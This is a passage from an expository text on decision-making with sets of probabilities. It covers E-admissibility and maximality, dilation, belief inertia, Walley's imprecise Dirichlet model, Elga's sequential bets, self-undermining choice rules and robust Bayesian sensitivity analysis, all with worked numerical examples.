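Of these rules, only E-admissibility can give different answers when the agent adds the averages. If the original set is closed, an option's lowest and highest expected values over the convex hull occur at members of the original set. Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, the Hurwicz mixture and interval dominance use only these two values. Maximality uses the lowest expected value of the difference between two options, which is also the same for both sets.

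An agent's set of probabilities for A could be {0.3, 0.7}, which contains just two values, or the whole interval [0.3, 0.7]. The agent can bet on A, bet against A, or take a sure 0.6.

| Option | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Bet against A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No choice between two options can reveal whether the agent's set is the whole interval from 0.3 to 0.7 or just {0.3, 0.7}. The difference between two expected values is a straight line in p, so if one option is better at both 0.3 and 0.7, it is better everywhere in between. With all three options available, the sure 0.6 is best only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible under the interval but not under {0.3, 0.7}.

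Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a test of this kind exists for any two different sets. They call a choice rule *coherent* if, for some set of distributions, convex or not, it permits exactly the options that are best under at least one member. This is E-admissibility without the convexity requirement. They also allow for sets of utility functions.

Their proof builds a menu of options for each distribution p. Let m be the smallest nonzero probability that p gives any state. If p gives every state some probability, the menu contains a sure payoff of m and, for each state j, a bet that pays m/p_j in that state and nothing otherwise, where p_j is the probability p gives to j. Under p, every option has an expected value of m, so all of them are permitted if p is in the set. Any other distribution gives some state a higher probability than p does, which makes the bet on that state worth more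 than m. So if p is not in the set, the agent must reject the sure payoff. (States with probability zero need a slightly different bet.) For p = 0.5, the menu is a bet on A, a bet against A and a sure 0.5. The sure 0.6 in the table is a coarser test, which detects any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. If two sets differ, at least one distribution belongs to only one of them, and the menu for that distribution tells them apart. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that this works for sets of any shape, even those with gaps.

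The theorem shows that convexity matters to choice, but not which set an agent should hold. Kyburg and Pittarelli think that adding the averages makes an agent needlessly indecisive, because more options become E-admissible. In this example, however, the added option is the sure 0.6, which is attractive. It is at most 0.1 below the best option under either distribution, while each bet can be 0.4 below. Randomising between the bets can't beat it under both distributions, because the expected values of any such plan at 0.3 and 0.7 add up to 1. The sure 0.45 in the earlier example was different, because a coin toss between the bets beat it under every distribution. The only objection to the sure 0.6 is that it isn't the best option under either admitted distribution, and this is weak unless the agent has positive grounds for excluding the probabilities in between.

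### Refusing to have a best guess

Levi's convexity requirement applies to an agent that has already suspended judgement, and does not determine whether it should have done so. Levi thinks it sometimes should, because any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who similarly holds that a person with a precise probability for every hypothesis is not giving the evidence its due.

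In a series of essays from 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues against the idea that one should always have a best guess and act on it. When evidence is thin or conflicting, several ways of weighing it can be equally defensible and yet give different probabilities. Someone who settles on one number has no reason to prefer it to nearby ones. Averaging the candidates requires weights, and choosing those raises the same problem. The need to act doesn't solve this problem either, since a person can pick an option without believing that it has the highest expected value. DiGiovanni therefore favours a set of distributions together with maximality.

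He applies this to people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. Such people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions and can describe other consequences only coarsely. He concludes that they should usually suspend judgement about which action is better overall.

Critics reply that the endpoints of an interval are arbitrary too. If nothing in the evidence favours 0.75 over 0.7497, nothing is likely to favour a lower bound of 0.45 over one of 0.42. DiGiovanni accepts that an agent may be unable to say exactly which distributions belong in its set. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay responding to his argument, raises the related problem that no clear line separates understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess from understanding it so coarsely that one must suspend judgement. The essay disputes the strongest version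 of his conclusion, that every attempt to do good impartially falls on the side of the line where one must suspend judgement, and holds that there are at least some contrived exceptions.

Still, an arbitrary endpoint matters less than an arbitrary single probability. If someone has a single probability for A, moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses their preference between a bet on A and a bet against it. Moving the lower end of an interval from 0.49 to 0.51 can create a preference where there was none, but it cannot reverse one. A reversal would require every probability in the old interval to favour one bet and every probability in the new interval to favour the other, which is impossible because the intervals overlap. So the objection shows that the boundary between having a preference and having none is rough, but not that intervals are no better than best guesses.

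### Does maximality use only the endpoints?

In 2026, critics of DiGiovanni's argument objected that maximality makes no use of most of the set. Suppose the probability of A is between 0.45 and 0.65. The value 0.45 is enough to show that an agent need not prefer a bet on A to a bet against it, and 0.65 is enough to show that it need not prefer the bet against A. The values in between make no difference, nor does the plausibility of these two, so the agent might as well hold {0.45, 0.65}. The critics add that although the interval leans towards A, the agent ends up with no preference between the bets, just like someone with a probability of exactly 0.5.

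The three-option example confirms the first part of the objection. Maximality permits the sure 0.6 under both {0.3, 0.7} and [0.3, 0.7], because neither bet beats it at both endpoints. With more than two states, the endpoints for a single event are not enough, because options must be compared under the same distribution, but maximality still permits the same options under a closed set and its convex hull. E-admissibility can give different results for the two, because it permits the sure 0.6 only if the set contains a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximality is therefore what makes the interior irrelevant, and an agent with a set of probabilities can take the interior into account by using E-admissibility instead.

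The comparison with 0.5 is less accurate, because someone whose probability is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between the two bets, while someone with the interval is undecided.

*Results* announces the winners of a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It includes a judge's account of an essay that makes Levi's complaint, objecting that DiGiovanni's rule can select "nowhere-optimal" actions, which are not best under any distribution in the set. The sure 0.6 is such an action under {0.3, 0.7}. In a reply to *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an essay that looks for more guidance in the set, a commenter doubts that the set contains anything meaningful beyond what its members agree on. But members can agree in more than one way. Under both 0.3 and 0.7, some bet is better than the sure 0.6, although it is a different bet in each case. E-admissibility rules out the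 sure 0.6 for this reason, while maximality permits it because no single bet is better under both.

An interval from 0.45 to 0.65 leans towards A, but both rules permit either bet when only the two bets are available. One proposal is to compare options by the midpoints of their ranges, which here means acting on a probability of 0.55. The decision then rests on a single probability again, and DiGiovanni is not convinced by the arguments for treating the two ends symmetrically. Another proposal is to drop the least plausible distributions before applying maximality. This uses more of what the agent believes, but the agent must rank the distributions by plausibility and decide how many to drop.

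### Why very wide sets permit almost everything

If the set contains every possible distribution, maximality rejects an option only if another pays more in every state. Otherwise, each rival does no better than the option in at least one state, and the set includes a distribution that gives that state probability 1. Probabilities then play no part in the choice. E-admissibility also rejects an option if some randomised choice among the others pays more on average in every state. With bets on and against A available, it would still reject a sure 0.45 but permit a sure 0.6.

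When the stakes are high, a set need not be nearly this wide to leave a choice open. Suppose an action brings a certain benefit of 1 and a side effect worth +1,000 with probability p and −1,000 otherwise, while doing nothing is worth 0. The action's expected value is 1 + 1,000(2p − 1), which is positive only if p is above 0.4995. An agent may therefore act or not act whether its probabilities run from 0.45 to 0.65 or only from 0.499 to 0.501. The certain benefit settles the choice only if the agent's range for p is very narrow or the side effect is small. DiGiovanni thinks that most attempts to improve the distant future resemble the case with the large side effect. He accepts that maximality then gives little guidance, because he thinks a rule should not favour an option when the evidence does not.

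Γ-maximin does give an answer here. With p between 0.45 and 0.65, the lowest expected value of acting is −99, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the agent should do nothing. But suppose that, whatever it chooses, the agent also loses an unrelated 1,000 in the states where the side effect is good and gains an unrelated 1,000 in the states where it is bad. Acting is now worth exactly 1 in every state, while doing nothing has an expected value as low as −300, so the agent should act under Γ-maximin. The difference in value between the two options is the same in every state as before, so the rule gives a definite answer only by making it depend on consequences that the agent's choice does not affect.

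## Updating a set and choosing in sequence

So far, each agent has had a fixed set and made a single choice. When an agent with a credal set receives evidence and makes several choices in sequence, it can behave in ways that no agent with a single distribution does. It may become less certain about an event whatever the evidence turns out to be, or learn nothing from a hundred observations. It may also refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit.

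### Conditioning every member

An agent with a single distribution p responds to evidence E by *conditioning*, which gives X the new probability p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). An agent with a credal set P usually replaces each member p with p(· | E) and drops only the members for which p(E) = 0.

Suppose the probability that a patient has a disease lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of people with the disease and 20 percent of people without it. After a positive result, a prior of 0.1 becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or 1/3, and a prior of 0.4 becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. The interval is now higher and wider. A negative result would have narrowed it to between about 0.01 and 0.08.

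Under this rule, every member of the credal set counts as much after the update as before, because the set assigns no weights to its members. A member that gave the evidence a probability of one in a million still counts as much as one that gave it 0.9. An agent with a second-order distribution would instead shift weight towards the distributions that predicted the evidence well.

### Dilation

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White described a case in which the interval becomes wider whatever the agent observes. The agent has no idea whether a proposition X is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that the agent can't tell which side is heads, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads,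 and if X is false, it landed tails. The agent has therefore learned that H, the proposition that the coin landed heads, is true exactly when X is.

Every member of the agent's set gives H a probability of 1/2 and treats H and X as independent. The members disagree about X, whose probability x runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Let E be the evidence that H and X are both true or both false. Then

p(E) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, and p(H | E) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

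The probability of H has gone from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin had landed with "not X" facing up, each member would have moved to 1 − x, and the interval would again run from 0.1 to 0.9. This is called *dilation*, which happens when the interval for an event widens whatever result the agent observes. The medical test is not an example, because a negative result would have narrowed the interval.

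White thought this counts against sets of probabilities. The coin is fair, and the agent still has no idea about X, so it seems odd to give up the probability of 1/2 for H. The agent can also predict before the toss that the interval will run from 0.1 to 0.9 afterwards, and it is hard to see why the agent shouldn't already hold an opinion it is sure to have in a minute. This can't happen with a single distribution, because the current probability of H is a weighted average of the probabilities the agent might have after the toss.

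The philosopher James Joyce replied that the wide interval is the right response, because the evidence ties the coin to X, and someone who is ignorant about X should then be just as ignorant about how the coin landed. The agent also ends up with a different opinion in each case. Every member of the set gives H and X the same probability after "X" comes up, and probabilities that add up to 1 after "not X" comes up. The interval for H is the same but the sets differ, which illustrates the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general warning that lower and upper probabilities leave out part of a belief state. Each member also still obeys the averaging rule, since x and 1 − x average to 1/2. Joyce's reply therefore answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open whether an agent who must bet on the coin is better off for having looked.

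*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) gives conditions for dilation in terms of the ratio p(A and E) / (p(A) p(E)). This ratio is above 1 if E is evidence for A under p, below 1 if E is evidence against A, and 1 if the two are independent. Suppose the interval for A becomes wider at both ends after every possible result. For any result E, let p be the member that gives A its lowest probability after E. That probability is below the old lower probability of A, and therefore below p(A), so E is evidence against A under p. By the same reasoning, E is evidence for A under the member that gives A its highest probability after E. The members therefore disagree, for every result E, about whether E is evidence for or against A. If the set is convex, it also contains a weighted average of these two members under which A and E are independent, because the ratio cannot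 pass from below 1 to above 1 without reaching 1.

A similar condition is sufficient. Dilation occurs if every result lowers A's probability under some member that gives A its lowest prior probability, and raises it under some member that gives A its highest. White's coin meets this condition because every member gives H the same prior probability, and "X" facing up raises the probability of H if x is above 1/2 and lowers it if x is below 1/2.

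Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler use this result to argue that the famous examples are less strange than they look. In White's example, the agent learns E, not X, and H is independent of E only if x is exactly 1/2. Someone who is sure that the upward side is no evidence about heads must therefore give X a probability of 1/2 in every member, and then no dilation occurs. If the agent really has no idea about X, it also has no idea whether seeing "X" should raise or lower its confidence in heads. White stresses that H and X are independent, which makes it seem that the agent has learned something irrelevant to the coin.

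Dilation also concerns single updates. Bayesians often answer the charge that priors are subjective with theorems under which differences between priors fade as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen recount in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that Seidenfeld and his coauthors studied dilation partly because the short run often matters more than the limit. For some sets, the differences between priors persist even in the long run.

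### Belief inertia

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin except that its chance of heads is the same on every toss. A *Beta prior* is a probability distribution over that unknown chance, given by two positive numbers a and b. It gives heads on the next toss a probability of a/(a + b). After k heads in n tosses, this becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n),

as if the agent had already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss.

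*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose set contains every Beta prior. Its interval for heads runs from 0 to 1, and still does after 100 tosses that all land heads. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. For example, the prior with a = 1 and b = 9,999 now gives heads a probability of 101/10,100, or 0.01, and larger values of b give probabilities closer to 0.

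Given enough tosses, the probability of heads under any prior in this set comes as close as anyone likes to the observed frequency. But no number of tosses is enough for all the priors at once, because the set always contains some that need more. Peden and colleagues point out that a set with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, rather than 0 and 1, is just as inert if the priors at those limits do not respond to evidence. An example of such a prior is one that puts all its weight on a single possible content of an urn.

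The obvious remedy is to leave out the most stubborn priors, but then the set no longer represents complete ignorance. Peden and colleagues note that unless the set includes distributions that give heads a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the agent is certain before the first toss that an infinite series of tosses will contain at least one head, even if nobody has examined the coin.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

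Walley proposed a set in 1996 that starts from an interval of 0 to 1 and still learns. His *imprecise Dirichlet model* takes its name from the Dirichlet distributions, which extend Beta distributions to more than two outcomes. For a coin, every prior in the set has the same total a + b = s, and the priors differ only in how they divide s between heads and tails. Before any toss, the share for heads can be anything between 0 and 1. After k heads in n tosses, the interval for heads on the next toss is

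[k/(n + s), (k + s)/(n + s)].

The lower end of the interval comes from giving nearly all of s to tails, and the upper end from giving nearly all of it to heads. With s = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the interval runs from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, it runs from 0.98 to 1. After n tosses the width is s/(n + s), which shrinks with every toss whatever the result, so the interval for the next toss never dilates.

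The model learns because s is fixed. Each prior counts for as much as s earlier tosses, and Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2, so a few dozen real tosses outweigh every prior in the set. With s = 100, the same 7 heads in 10 tosses would leave an interval from 0.064 to 0.973. The right value of s cannot be determined from the tosses, but an agent who therefore allowed every positive s would be back to the set of all Beta priors and would learn nothing.

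So the agent escapes inertia by fixing how fast it learns, while staying completely imprecise about which way the coin leans. A critic can fairly call the choice of s arbitrary. Its effect fades with more data, and after a thousand tosses the interval is no wider than 0.002 with s = 2 and 0.091 with s = 100. But the choice matters most when there are few observations, which is also when someone is most likely to want a set of probabilities.

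### What a wide set costs in a betting game

Peden and colleagues measured how much simulated players lose by learning slowly. In each round, a player sees four new tosses of a coin, then bets on heads, bets on tails or abstains for the next toss. A bet on heads costs a random price δ between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if it wins. A bet on tails costs 1 − δ. Each test has 1,000 rounds with one coin, and players remember all earlier tosses. The coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the test.

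One player, called Stan, has a single flat prior with a = b = 1. Another has a set of priors that runs from a = 1, b = 99 to a = 99, b = 1, and chooses using a Hurwicz mixture with a weight of 3/4 on the highest expected payoff and 1/4 on the lowest, because this rule had done best among the rules for sets in earlier tests. Stan earned about as much as this player when the coin was not extreme and more when it was. In the earlier tests, no version of the set-based player did better than Stan overall. Peden and colleagues call this the *Ambiguity Dilemma*, a choice between a set wide enough to represent ignorance and one narrow enough for the player to learn quickly and bet well.

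They illustrate it with a coin that has landed heads 8 times in 9 tosses, where a bet on heads costs 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 9/11, or 0.818, so he bets on heads. The other player's interval runs from 0.083 to 0.982. Under the Hurwicz mixture, a bet on heads scores 0.057 and a bet on tails scores 0.393, so this player bets on tails.

The choice of priors explains this result better than the use of a set does. If L and U are the lower and upper probabilities of heads, the score for heads minus the score for tails is L + U − 2δ. The player therefore bets on heads exactly when the midpoint of the interval is above the price δ, and the weights of 3/4 and 1/4 don't affect the choice. Here the midpoint is 0.532, the same probability that a single prior with a = b = 50 would give. In effect, the player bets like someone who has already seen 50 heads and 50 tails.

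With Walley's model and s = 2, the midpoint after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Stan's probability. A player with that set would start with an interval from 0 to 1 and then place the same bets as Stan in every round. Peden and colleagues could reply that a set which narrows this quickly overstates how much ten tosses reveal, and they make a similar complaint about narrower sets. But the dilemma is then about how fast an agent should learn, a question that also applies to single distributions. Since the bets are the same, this game gives no reason to prefer the set to the flat prior either.

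Another remedy for inertia is to drop members that predicted badly. A rule called *Alpha Cut* drops a distribution if the probability it gave the evidence is less than a fixed fraction α of the highest probability that any member gave it. An agent who starts with every Beta prior can then learn. With α = 0.75, a single head changes the agent's interval for heads from [0, 1] to [0.75, 1]. But if the coin always lands heads, the next 199 tosses don't change the interval. Peden and colleagues also found that, under this rule, the upper probability of heads need not equal one minus the lower probability of tails. In the betting game, their Alpha Cut player did no better than the player who conditioned every member, and they conclude that the rule's problems outweigh its advantages.

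### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no acceptable rule exists for choosing with a set of probabilities. In his example, an agent is offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet 1 loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false. Bet 2 wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. The agent knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

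If H has probability p, Bet 1 has expected value 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet 2 has expected value 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. At least one bet has positive expected value at every p, so an agent who maximises expected value under a single distribution never refuses both. Now suppose p can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and an agent applies Γ-maximin to each bet separately. The lowest expected value of each bet is −2.5, so the agent refuses both and ends up with nothing. The same happens with any interval that extends below 0.4 and above 0.6. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse each bet but do not require it, so an agent who follows either rule may also end up with nothing.

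The obvious reply is that the agent should plan ahead, since it knows that both offers are coming. There are four possible plans.

| Plan | If H | If not H | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Take only Bet 1 | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | p is at most 0.4 |
| Take only Bet 2 | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | p is at least 0.6 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | p is from 0.4 to 0.6 |

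Elga's example is a problem for Γ-maximin only if the agent ignores what it knows about the second offer. An agent that already holds Bet 1 will take Bet 2, because the two together guarantee a gain of 5, while Bet 1 alone has a lowest expected value of −2.5. If it had refused Bet 1, it would refuse Bet 2 as well. An agent that foresees this takes Bet 1 at the start, then Bet 2, and gains 5.

Under E-admissibility, an agent that plans ahead can still end up refusing both bets, even though the plan of refusing both is impermissible. The agent may refuse Bet 1 because taking only Bet 2 is the best plan at some p in the set. When Bet 2 arrives, the agent may refuse that too, because it has a negative expected value at p = 0.3.

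An agent could avoid this by *resolute choice*, choosing a plan at the start and carrying it out even if its later beliefs would permit something else. Alternatively, past choices could limit later ones. An agent that has refused Bet 1 would then have to act on a distribution under which the refusal was part of the best plan. All such distributions have p of at least 0.6, which makes Bet 2 worth 5 or more. Elga objected that the agent has learned nothing about H by refusing a bet. Two people with the same evidence and goals, facing the same last offer, should have the same options, even if one of them refused an earlier bet and the other was never offered it.

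His objection has some force, but people often have reasons other than evidence about the world to stick to a plan. A traveller who could equally well go to either of two towns has reason not to turn round halfway to one of them. Similarly, the agent in Elga's example has no preference among the three plans that include a bet, but if it refuses Bet 1 and then Bet 2, it ends up worse off than if it had taken both, whether or not H is true.

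*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) describes a more radical reply. Some philosophers regard a person at different times as different choosers, and a group of choosers can miss a sure gain without any of them being irrational. Pettigrew himself doubts arguments of this kind because they test a rule on a sequence of choices designed to defeat it, and the rule might do well elsewhere. To weigh the good cases against the bad ones, we need a rule for decisions under uncertainty, and the dispute is about which rule to use.

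### Paying to avoid free information

Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good both showed that an agent who maximises expected utility under a single distribution never has reason to turn down free information before a decision. The agent can still choose what it would have chosen without the information, and it will choose differently only if another option now has higher expected utility. So looking first is at least as good on average. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

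Suppose that, in the case of White's coin, the agent can have either a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. It can choose right away or first look, for free, at which side is facing up. If it doesn't look, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 under every member of the set, so the agent takes the bet. If it looks, the probability of heads runs from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever side is up. The lowest expected value of the bet is then 0.1, so under Γ-maximin the agent takes the sure 0.4. The agent can foresee all this before looking, so it would pay up to 0.1 to keep the coin covered, which is the difference between the bet's expected value of 0.5 and the 0.4 it would take after looking.

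After the agent looks, E-admissibility permits both the bet and the sure 0.4. If the agent expects to take the bet whatever it sees, looking changes nothing. If it expects to take the sure 0.4, it has reason to avoid looking. It does best by using one member of the set throughout. Under the member with x = 0.9, the best plan is to bet if "X" comes up and take the sure 0.4 otherwise, which has an expected value of (0.9 + 0.4)/2, or 0.65. By the argument of Ramsey and Good, looking does not lower expected value under any member if the agent then chooses the option with the highest expected value under that same member.

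Seidenfeld compared E-admissibility and Γ-maximin in 2004 and counted the aversion to free information against Γ-maximin. Steele and the philosopher Seamus Bradley later argued that Ramsey and Good's guarantee does not carry over to sets of probabilities under any plausible rule. They prefer rules that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to avoid it. This favors E-admissibility over Γ-maximin, but E-admissibility still does not ensure that an agent will always be willing to look at free evidence.

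The agent can again avoid this problem through resolute choice. Before looking, it can commit to taking the bet whatever it sees. This plan is worth 0.5 under every member of the set and is the best plan by Γ-maximin, but carrying it out requires the agent to act against its updated beliefs. Another remedy is to change the update rule so that later choices always agree with the best earlier plan, as some theoretical learning agents do.

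### Using a rule to choose a rule

Planning ahead solved the problem that Elga's bets posed for Γ-maximin because the agent could combine the two offers. It doesn't help if the agent will get only one offer and does not yet know which. Suppose each of Elga's bets is equally likely to be offered. Accepting whichever bet comes has an expected value of 2.5 whether or not H is true, because the agent is equally likely to win 15 or lose 10. Refusing has a value of 0. Judging these policies in advance by Γ-maximin, the agent prefers to accept, but it will refuse once an offer arrives.

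Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use this kind of conflict to test decision rules. They imagine an agent who doesn't know which decision it will face and must choose a *picking strategy*, which specifies an option for every decision that might arise. A rule is *self-undermining* if an agent who uses it to compare these strategies must reject every strategy that follows the rule. They argue that no such rule can be correct, because it can't be irrational to follow a rule that gives the right answer about every choice. They compare such a rule to David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a different one.

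Their example against Γ-maximin uses Ellsberg's urn, with black in place of blue. The agent has an equal chance of facing each of two decisions.

| Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1: bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Decision 1: bet on black, plus 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision 2: bet on red or yellow, plus 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Decision 2: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

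In each decision, an agent who uses Γ-maximin takes the bet with a known probability and gives up the extra 1. Averaged over the two decisions, this strategy is worth 5 whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is red, for instance, it pays 10 in the first decision and nothing in the second. The opposite strategy, which takes the ambiguous bet each time, is worth 6 whatever the colour, so an agent who compares the two strategies by Γ-maximin must prefer it. Any extra payment above zero gives the same result, because without it the two strategies tie at 5.

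An agent with a single distribution does not have this problem. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that if such an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility in every decision, its strategy also has the highest expected utility. Their proof assumes that the options do not influence the state of the world. The agent may treat the decision it faces as evidence about the world, as long as it updates on that evidence before it chooses.

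The example against Γ-maximin depends on the agent having a precise probability of facing each decision. If the chance of facing the first decision could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected value is 4.33 for the agent's own strategy and 4 for the opposite strategy, so Γ-maximin favours the agent's own strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues have a more general result against the rule, which covers many possible decisions, but it also assumes precise probabilities for them. They consider it troubling enough that the rule fails for someone with good evidence about which decisions to expect. That seems right when a known lottery selects the decision, but it is less clear when the agent has as little evidence about which decisions it will face as about the urn.

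Pettigrew's earlier draft concluded that nearly all the rules for sets undermine themselves. The later paper reaches a milder conclusion about E-admissibility and maximality. An agent who chooses one member of its set and always does what is best under that member follows both rules in every decision, and both rules permit this strategy. But if the state of the world is independent of which decision comes up under every member, E-admissibility permits only strategies of this kind. The bet on red in the first decision requires a probability for black of at most 7/30, and the bet on black or yellow in the second requires at least 13/30. No member meets both conditions, so the agent may make either choice when it comes but may not plan to make both. Levi's claim that indeterminate beliefs permit the typical choices in Ellsberg's problem therefore holds for each decision separately but not, at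 these payoffs, for a strategy that covers both.

Maximality rejects fewer strategies. If the two decisions are equally likely, it rejects the pair of choices that people usually make, but if their chances are 0.1 and 0.9, it rejects no strategy. Maximality becomes as strict as E-admissibility if the agent has precise probabilities for the decisions it might face, and these are spread so widely that a tie for the best option has probability zero under every distribution in the agent's set. For example, the agent might expect to be offered a bet on a particular event at a price that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

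Pettigrew and colleagues also find that an agent is often not permitted to pick at random among the options that a rule leaves open, though this might seem the natural way to use such a rule. Choosing at random in each decision usually amounts to following different probability functions in the set at different times. Under every function in the set, the expected result is better if the agent follows that function throughout.

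Someone who accepts these results chooses one distribution from the set and acts on it in every decision. This is close to what Levi called imprecision, where a single distribution guides the agent but nobody knows which. Pettigrew and colleagues deny that the two are the same, because their agent is still undecided, rather than indifferent, between many options. They leave open how far their view differs from the view that evidence permits several precise priors and each person may adopt any one of them. An agent that follows one member of its set throughout still makes the same choices as an agent that had only that distribution from the start.

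## Robust Bayesian practice and neural networks that carry it out

Many statisticians turn to sets of priors because they have one prior that seems reasonable but know that other people would have chosen differently, and they want to find out whether the difference affects their conclusion. In the *robust Bayesian* approach, the statistician chooses a set of priors, which this literature calls a *class*, updates every member on the data, and finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity the decision depends on. If the same decision is best across the whole range, it doesn't matter which of these priors is right. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), the statisticians George Box and Peter Huber seem to have introduced this approach independently.

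### The ε-contamination class

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to replace an old treatment with a new one. Let θ be the unknown difference between the two, and let A be the event that the new one is better. The *likelihood* of a value of θ is the probability of the observed data if that value is correct. The *marginal likelihood* m of the data is the average likelihood under a prior. The *posterior* is the prior conditioned on the data.

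A common class starts with a base prior π and lets a fraction ε of it be anything at all. Its members are the priors

(1 − ε)π + εq,

where q can be any distribution. This is the *ε-contamination class*. The range is easy to compute because the most extreme q puts all its weight on a single value of θ. To make A as probable as possible after the data, q goes on the value inside A with the highest likelihood, M_in. To make A as improbable as possible, q goes on the value outside A with the highest likelihood, M_out. If p is the posterior probability of A under the base prior, the bounds are

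upper = [(1 − ε)mp + εM_in] / [(1 − ε)m + εM_in],

lower = (1 − ε)mp / [(1 − ε)m + εM_out].

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) states these bounds in an equivalent form and credits them to Huber. For the hospital, let ε = 0.1, m = 0.2, p = 0.9, M_in = 0.6 and M_out = 0.3. The upper bound is (0.162 + 0.06)/(0.18 + 0.06), or 0.925. The lower bound is 0.162/(0.18 + 0.03), or 0.771.

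Suppose that switching is worth 1 if the new treatment is better and −4 if it is not, compared with 0 for keeping the old one. Switching has a positive expected value only if the probability of A is above 0.8. The base prior gives 0.9, so a statistician who used it alone would recommend switching. Some other priors in the class give values below 0.8, so the class as a whole does not determine whether to switch.

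The range for A has also widened. It was 0.1 before the data, because this class gives every event a prior range of exactly ε, and it is 0.154 afterwards. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls any such widening dilation, but in the stricter sense of the term the range must widen whatever the data are.

Ranges get wide when some value of θ predicts the data much better than the base prior does as a whole. Suppose the base posterior of some event is only 0.05, but the data are 50 times as probable under one value inside the event as under the base prior. With ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.855, because the tenth of the prior that is free to vary can be placed entirely on that value, where it receives most of the posterior probability. This is a case of *prior-data conflict*, in which the true value lies in a region to which the base prior gave very little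 probability. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict and may not be when there is.

### When the range does not settle the decision

The hospital can collect more data. If the new treatment is better, every value outside A will normally come to fit the data poorly. For example, if the new data raise the base posterior to 0.95 and reduce M_out/m from 1.5 to 0.5, the lower bound rises to 0.9, and switching is best under every prior in the class.

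The hospital can also look for reasons to narrow the class of priors. The lower bound reaches 0.8 when ε is 1/13, or about 0.077, so someone willing to let only 7 percent of the prior vary would switch. But the reasons should come from what the hospital knows about treatments of this kind, because a statistician who lowers ε until the analysis favors switching has gone back to using the base prior.

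If the hospital must decide now, it can apply a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. The expected value of switching runs from −0.14 to 0.63, so Γ-maximin keeps the old treatment, while maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice. Alternatively, the statistician can report the range of probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is useful when readers have different stakes, because a hospital that would switch at any probability above 0.7 and one that needs 0.95 can both use the same report.

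### Power-scaling

Few analysts report any of this, partly because in many models each new prior requires another long computation. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) offer a check that needs less computation, which they have released as the software package priorsense. They raise the prior density to a power α close to 1, which concentrates the prior if α is above 1 and flattens it if α is below 1.

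Analysts usually approximate a posterior by thousands of random draws. They can reuse these draws to get the posterior under the altered prior by giving each draw θ a weight of p(θ)^(α − 1), where p is the original prior density. In an example from the paper, the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the data alone suggest a value of 5, give or take 1. The posterior mean is 4.31. It moves to 4.63 if α is 0.5 and to 3.79 if α is 2, so the prior clearly affects the result.

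Kallioinen and colleagues apply the same change to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations. If the posterior is sensitive to both changes, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data provide little information about the question. For example, if a researcher expects a rare event about once in 1,000 cases and finds none in 100, the conclusion still rests mostly on the prior. The software measures how far the posterior moves as a single number and warns when it is 0.05 or more. For a standard normal distribution, 0.05 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

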